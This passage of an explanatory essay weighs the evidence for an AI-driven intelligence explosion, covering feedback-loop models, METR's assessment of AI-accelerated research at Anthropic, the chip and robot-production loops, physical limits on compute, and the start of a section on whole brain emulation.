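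*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an essay on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, takes the opposite view. It argues that a country could not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics, because demand for mathematicians is small and mathematical skill helps too little in other professions. AI has made rapid gains in mathematics and coding but has not noticeably improved most other jobs.

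Both sides have some evidence, because a learning algorithm can work in many fields even if the data it needs exist in only some of them. The transformer spread easily to fields with huge collections of text or images, but nobody has a comparable record of how skilled people do most jobs. Patel's prediction depends on AI researchers finding algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system might discover such algorithms, and its progress could then broaden quite suddenly.

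Even the narrow loop could speed up for a while and then stall, which has been called a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to about 50, so overall efficiency never quite doubles. Further progress then depends on the process that AI cannot improve.

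A process may also be close to its limit. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If they already use 50% of the chip's capacity, improving them can at most double their speed. AI is probably most useful where a computer can check the results using few resources, as it can with kernels, and less useful in designing new kinds of models, where each test takes more. A company that automates the easy parts first could therefore see several months of rapid progress that would be weak evidence of its pace in later years.

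### Testing the loop against data

Cunningham and colleagues describe a "core feedback loop" in which greater algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.2%, the strength is 0.4. The growth exponent is this strength plus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 0.9 and the loop fades. An exponent above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers or chips don't grow.

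To compare this condition with data, they rewrote it as a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency)

One analysis sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

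No study has measured the productivity gain per point, so one estimate is based on two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

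The threshold is uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Some cover only pre-training, while others cover every stage. If research effort triples every year, as they assumed, each estimate implies a different return to research and a different threshold.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (λ/β) | Gain needed per index point |
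|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2–4% per point, below the threshold for every growth rate in the table. Research output also rises less than staff productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour.

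However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points had each added 3%, the last eight must have added about 15% each to reach a fourfold gain. The loop could therefore be near the threshold now even if it was well below it for most of the period. The method also assumes steady progress, but METR found a recent acceleration in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, as described in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

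Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he calculates that the feedback loop of AI systems improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who joined Google DeepMind to study the economics of advanced AI, also doubt that an explosion is near. According to Smith, their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

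Their result makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, because progress can accelerate even when each improvement costs more than the last. If λ/β is 1.2 and human researchers double algorithmic efficiency every year, they need 78% more research effort each year to keep up that pace, so each doubling is much more expensive than the last. If AI systems did the research instead, each doubling of efficiency would double the workforce without any extra compute. That is more than the 78% increase needed, so progress would accelerate. Part of the higher cost may also come from rising researcher salaries rather than from ideas becoming harder to find.

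## What has been measured inside the AI companies

Estimating the strength of the software loop requires knowing how much AI already speeds up AI research, but companies keep most of that data private. The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers use AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

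### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of merged code. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

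KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for one.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he promised that Anthropic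 would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The index assigns each model an ability level and each test a difficulty level, and assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. A model can therefore receive a score after taking only some of the tests. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link this version to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

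METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gained as much on this measure in one year as it had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

The interval covers only errors in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is larger. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. As with Elo ratings in chess, the measured speed of progress depends partly on the scale.

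The estimate also depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that the last finished training in September or October. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

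Without those models, Anthropic's progress could be explained by one large jump in the spring with Claude Mythos, a new and bigger family of models, and no change in the underlying pace. The forum user dprkay (2026) tested this explanation in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's graph. A jump alone no longer fits, but a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. So the acceleration probably did not come from Mythos alone, but its size depends on how much of the rise is attributed to the Mythos jump.

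METR based its overall judgement on both the redacted evidence and the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them. Some members disagreed. METR said the estimate could be too high, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow and the index favours tasks with checkable answers. It could also be too low, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

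### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was running at 1.9 times the old rate, that share implies a rate of about 1.2 times without AI. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and most of METR's reasons are in the redacted text.

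One argument for a large share is that the speed-up has lasted. The podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but cannot explain why it has continued for so long. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

OpenAI's history weakens that argument. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch's public index in 2024, and kept up the new pace. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the acceleration. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train on large numbers of problems to work through many steps before answering. The blogger suspects that Anthropic's acceleration a year later came from a late switch to reasoning models.

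This is a serious alternative, because it shows that one change of method can bring a lasting increase in speed. But Anthropic had already released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if the scale of this training mattered more than its first use. It could also hold for late 2025 but not for October 2026, which is roughly how METR divided the credit.

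For now, AI helps mostly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. METR found no highly significant contributions that AI had made on its own. McCandlish took this to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

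Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the rating. This and the earlier finding can both be true if Claude leads many routine projects and few important ones. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the part Claude already leads.

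METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave little indication of how close the company's estimate of its AI-driven research speedup was to a factor of two. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were starting to "saturate", meaning that models scored too near the top for further gains to register, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might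 be higher. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why self-reports mislead

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their work. The average answer in October was a speedup of about 12 times, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a company's research speeds up less than the work of its individual staff.

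Such impressions can be wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it had made them faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

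Answers also depend on what a survey asks. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the gains of 1.4 to 2 times were in the value of the work, while the median gain in speed was threefold. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have left undone, which are often worth less. Looking back at March 2025, respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold. The trial found a loss at about that time, though with different people and tools.

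In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It may also be unclear what an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise measure called serial labour acceleration. A factor of four means that AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. In the spring, the writer considered a factor of four very unlikely by that definition.

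Records of output avoid some of these problems but have others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless tried to infer a gain in research output from the extra code. He assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, and found that each researcher's effective output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed. In a simple version of the calculation, research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code and nothing else changes. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, but if each line is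 half as useful as before, output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures. They also come from a task whose results are easy to check, and do not measure how much faster Anthropic can train a real model.

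### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. She estimates their speedup at about tenfold, using a three-step argument.

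Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Suppose algorithms and compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the total rate of progress to double, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is three times its old rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

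Her second step is about research into better algorithms, which needs both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes the two matter equally, with the speed of research proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour that was enough to double progress at first is no longer enough several months later. Human hiring continues at much the same rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, and stresses that it could be well off in either direction. She compares the result to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as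 many people.

The amount of labour required depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, requires about 2.6 times as much labour before the last step. A speed-up of 3, the high end, requires 25 times as much. The labour required also depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If other causes supplied a fifth of a doubling in speed, AI would have had to raise the contribution of algorithms from 0.7 to 1.5, and the labour required would fall from nine times as much to less than five.

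The square root in the second step is a strong assumption, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output, so AI could have tripled algorithmic progress only if compute for experiments also grew faster, or if there was some gain that the formula leaves out.

Cotra's allowance for harder ideas might also be too small. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, the return to research is 1, and researchers don't duplicate work. After six months at twice the normal rate, algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and keeping up the pace would take three times as much labour as at the start. The total uplift would be about 12. At 2.5 times the normal rate, it would be more than 30, well above what even Anthropic's employees claim,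 so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, which she finds striking, but the agreement adds little support because the polls are weak evidence and her range is wide. She is right more generally that, if AI caused the overall doubling, the people who write the algorithms must be getting more help than the doubling suggests, because compute supplies part of AI progress and did not speed up.

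She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But that forecast depends on whether the next improvement in AI will bring a larger or smaller increase in speed, which a measured doubling cannot show.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public data show no comparable change across the industry. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the models released in 2026 stayed close to that trend. This does not contradict METR. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up and then set the pace for the industry, while Anthropic fell behind, sped up in late 2025 and caught up. If so, the industry's best score could have kept rising at the same rate even if one company's rate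 had doubled. The public data also leave out Anthropic's newest internal models.

Tests on real research give more reason for doubt. In his September article on the intelligence explosion, Naam looked at how OpenAI's successive models did on research tasks from the company's own work, and read the results as flat. These tasks are closer to what matters for the software loop than most tests in the index. But they measure what a model can do alone, while most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people and models working together.

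In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic has stronger models in house. Still, the results match what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI was useful for carrying out experiments but could not yet be trusted to produce the finding.

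OpenAI claims similarly limited progress. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

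### Telling a lasting speed-up from a compounding one

If Anthropic's acceleration was a single step, its rate of progress should stay steady at the higher level or fall back, but if the acceleration compounds, the rate should keep rising. dprkay puts the rise in AECI since October 2025 at about 29 points a year. A steady rate would add another 29 points by October 2027, while a second 1.9-fold acceleration would add about 55. The published estimate can't show whether the acceleration is compounding, because it only compares the average rates before and after October 2025. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, but no figures for them are public.

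If Cotra is right that ideas are becoming harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more labour just to hold progress at twice its old pace, and progress should slow if that contribution stops growing. If the doubled pace lasted for years without faster growth in compute or staff, that would suggest that AI's help is still increasing, or that ideas are not becoming harder to find as quickly as she thinks.

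Progress at other companies can test nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic sped up only because it adopted large-scale reasoning training late, OpenAI should not speed up a second time, because it took that step in 2024. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI and other companies with similar tools should speed up too, and the public index should eventually rise above its trend.

Separate figures for each stage of training would also help. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pre-training had improved over time and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Reasoning training comes after pre-training, so it could not directly explain a faster improvement in this measure. Companies would also have to publish how much compute they used, since larger training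 runs lower perplexity even if the algorithms stay the same.

To measure AI's contribution to research directly, a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the previous model for a few months, and compare how much training compute each group's discoveries save. Ideas would spread between the teams, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether each one adds more to research than the last, and whether the gain is close to the roughly 15% per index point that a self-sustaining loop may require.

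## More and better chips, and factories run by machines

Even if better algorithms alone cannot keep AI progress accelerating, AI systems could help sustain the acceleration by designing better chips and running the factories that make them. These physical feedback loops take longer than the software loop, but diminishing returns may weaken them less.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill sorted the scenarios by how much of the industry machines take over. In a software intelligence explosion, AI does the work of all AI researchers, and the supply of chips can stay the same. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also does the research of chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In a full-stack explosion,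 robots do the physical work too, from mining raw materials to building and running chip factories, or fabs.

| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Making enough new chips (many months) | 75% | 10^18-fold |
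| Full-stack | Building new fabs (years) | 90% | 10^23-fold |

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump in AI capability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, better software could produce about four more such jumps, better chips another two, and more chips nearly two.

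The chances in the table are very rough. They apply only once machines do all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also gives the chance that each loop is strong enough by itself, at 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one loop is strong enough would be about 97%. The lower figure of 90% makes sense if the estimates share assumptions that could be wrong.

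Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can record their own staff at work. Chip research is more varied, relies on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Robotics has progressed even more slowly. A software explosion might therefore raise effective compute a thousandfold within months, then stall until the chip feedback loops began. If it raised effective compute a millionfold or more, AI might find much faster ways to build fabs, and the later loops would start quickly. In a third scenario, neither software nor chip research is enough to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until automated factories gradually speed it up.

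### Better chips from the same fabs

A fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a better printing machine takes longer, because ASML has to build it and the fab has to install it. Even a new design makes little difference until fabs have made enough of the new chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips grows at the same rate, it takes a year to make as many new chips as already exist. A company could get results sooner by reserving the new chips for its largest training runs.

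The return to chip research has been about 5, but *Three types of intelligence explosion* notes that it would be lower for thinking alone. The research inputs behind that figure include laboratories and test equipment, which AI researchers running on computers would not supply.

Suppose researchers' labour accounts for 30% of the inputs and everything else stays fixed. In the simplest economic model, doubling the labour raises total research effort by 23%, which produces 1.5 doublings in calculations per dollar. Progress accelerates because this is more than one doubling. If labour accounted for less than 20%, progress would slow down. The model also assumes that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, which is as uncertain for chips as for AI.

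### Machines that build machines

If robots could build more robots and everything robots need, their number would grow exponentially without any new inventions, because twice as many robots could build twice as many each year. Their growth exponent would start at 1, and any improvement they made to their own design would raise it, unless raw materials became harder to extract at the same pace. Software lacks this baseline growth because better algorithms come only from new ideas. This supports Davidson and MacAskill's claim in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

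The economists Trammell and Korinek reached a similar conclusion about the whole economy. In the growth models they reviewed, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, and each past change of growth mode took less than one doubling time of the old mode. If that pattern holds, the change to a robot economy would take less than fifteen years.

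A doubling time depends mainly on how much a dollar's worth of capital, such as machines and buildings, produces in a year:

growth rate of capital = s × y − d

Here y is the yearly output per dollar of capital, s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If y is 1, s is 0.8 and d is 0.1, capital grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in almost exactly one year.

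In the US economy as a whole, y is only about a third, partly because houses and roads make up much of the capital and many machines stand idle at night. With that value and the same s and d, doubling takes about four years. The capital also has to include the robots that replace human workers. If every dollar's worth of factory needs 50 cents' worth of robots, the one-year doubling time rises to 1.6 years.

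The formula also assumes that new capital starts producing at once. If every factory took two years to build, the economy in the one-year example would double only every 2.2 years. An estimate based on existing factories can therefore be too optimistic even if its figure for their output is correct.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times of a week. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. An economy that doubled every week would have to produce about 36 times the value of its capital each year, even if nothing wore out and new machines started work immediately. Ordinary factories produce far less than that, so weekly doubling depends on technology nobody has built.

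Some living things do reproduce that fast. *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives the example of fruit flies, whose females lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, a pair of flies could become 202 in eight days, and their total brain tissue would double about once a day. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a self-reproducing industry would have to mine and refine its own materials.

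Robot production today is far from any of these speeds. It doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement at a joint. Its supply limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Even so, 500,000 robots a year is small compared with the roughly 12 million workers in US manufacturing alone, so a robot economy would probably need a lot of human labour to get started.

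### Buying chips with AI revenue

Revenue creates a feedback loop even if people still do all the work of making chips. A company sells a better model, uses the revenue to buy more compute, and trains an even better model. This could accelerate progress when the software loop alone would fade.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that combines the two loops. Progress accelerates if their contributions add up to more than 1. The earlier example of a fading software loop, with a strength of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, contributes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Suppose that 1% more training compute raises capability by 2%, that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.15%, and that purchases of compute grow in proportion to revenue. The money loop then adds 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates. If revenue rose by more than 0.5% for each 1% increase in capability, the money loop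 would be enough even without better algorithms.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines this loop with the effects that research in one field has on others. In a simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to singular growth within six years. The equations must break down before then, as the 1960 population equation did, but the simulation shows how a little automation outside software could help keep progress accelerating.

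The loop currently depends largely on investors' expectations. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the companies' spending. Investors can finance chips years before sales justify them, but they can also stop if they lose confidence.

The size of the economy sets another limit. If yearly spending on AI compute were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 81% after four years and pass 100% a few months later. Spending growth would have to slow well before that. From then on, compute could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the world economy grew, so the loop would depend on AI making the whole economy grow faster.

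### Fabs, memory, materials and power

The world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Part of that growth came from better designs and from using existing chip factories for AI chips instead of other products. Once the advanced factories are making only AI chips, producing more of them will require new factories, which take years to build. Cheaper intellectual labor does little to shorten that wait until machines can also build the factories and make their equipment.

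A shortage of memory can limit the production of AI chips even when processors are plentiful. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside it to hold the model's numbers, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. With enough memory for one million AI chips, making ten million processors still gives only one million usable chips. High prices encourage these companies to expand, but they have to build fabs too.

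Shortages of raw materials may be easier to overcome. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that when materials have become scarce in the past, innovation has more than made up for it. But those innovations usually had decades to develop. An industry that used 1% of the world's copper and doubled every year would need the entire supply in less than seven years.

Electricity could run short even sooner. Suppose AI data centres draw 50 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the world's average electricity supply. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and each calculation takes 30% less energy every year, they will need all the world's electricity in about five years. Growth in computing capacity must therefore slow soon unless electricity supply expands enormously or chip efficiency improves much faster.

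Local opposition makes it harder to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s finding that opponents stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Companies can move some projects elsewhere, including abroad, so a cancellation may only cause a delay. But even short delays matter to a loop that is supposed to double every few months.

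### The physical cost of computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per calculation. *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with the current kind of technology and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit. A chip a million times as efficient as the H100 would use about 240 times the minimum for a single bit per calculation. Each calculation erases many bits, so there would be little room for further improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

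The limit for software is much less certain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that developers will first need about 10^29 calculations to train an AI system that matches the best humans, while a person learns with about 10^24, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement. Their figure for a person is what a brain would reach by performing 10^15 calculations a second for thirty years. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 a second would reduce the gap to 10,000-fold. Davidson and his colleagues then add a further ten-millionfold improvement for algorithms better than the brain's, but this is a guess with hardly any evidence behind it.

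They also estimate that energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as many chips. Starting from the 50 gigawatts assumed above, that would take 5,000 terawatts. To supply that much power, solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover an area about the size of all the land on Earth. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so collecting all the Sun's light in space would allow roughly another billionfold increase. Long before industry reached either limit, people would have to decide how much land and power to give to machines.

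## Running human minds on computers

Whole brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom described it in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), would create a digital mind by scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Chalmers used this possibility to argue that human-level AI can exist, and Hanson based a detailed forecast of a future economy on it. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole insect brains, but nobody has emulated even a worm.

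The neural networks in today's AI models are based only on the brain's general plan, and training sets the strength of their connections. In an emulation, the connection strengths would come from measurements of one person's brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the processes in the writer's brain and not just their results.

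### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three steps:

1. **Scanning.** With current methods, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
2. **Interpreting the scan.** Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It then has to estimate how strong each synapse is and how each type of cell responds.
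3. **Simulating.** A computer updates the state of every cell from moment to moment, while a virtual or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

These steps require rules for how single cells and synapses behave, but not a theory of how billions of them produce thought. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without having read the code of every game it can run.

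The main unknown is how much detail a model of the brain needs. A console emulator can ignore the electric currents in the original chips because only the ones and zeros they represent affect the game. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it, since tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If the brain also lacks it, emulation may be impossible in practice.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at a workshop in 2007, most of the experts chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 tracks when each neuron fires and how its synapses change, level 5 adds electric currents and ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. Two participants thought early emulations might need levels 8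 or 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more optimistic about emulation than most neuroscientists.

Experiments could show better than polls how detailed a brain scan needs to be. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether an emulation built from the scan still shows the trained response. This would test whether a scan at a given level of detail captures what one individual has learned.

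### Copies, speed and experiments

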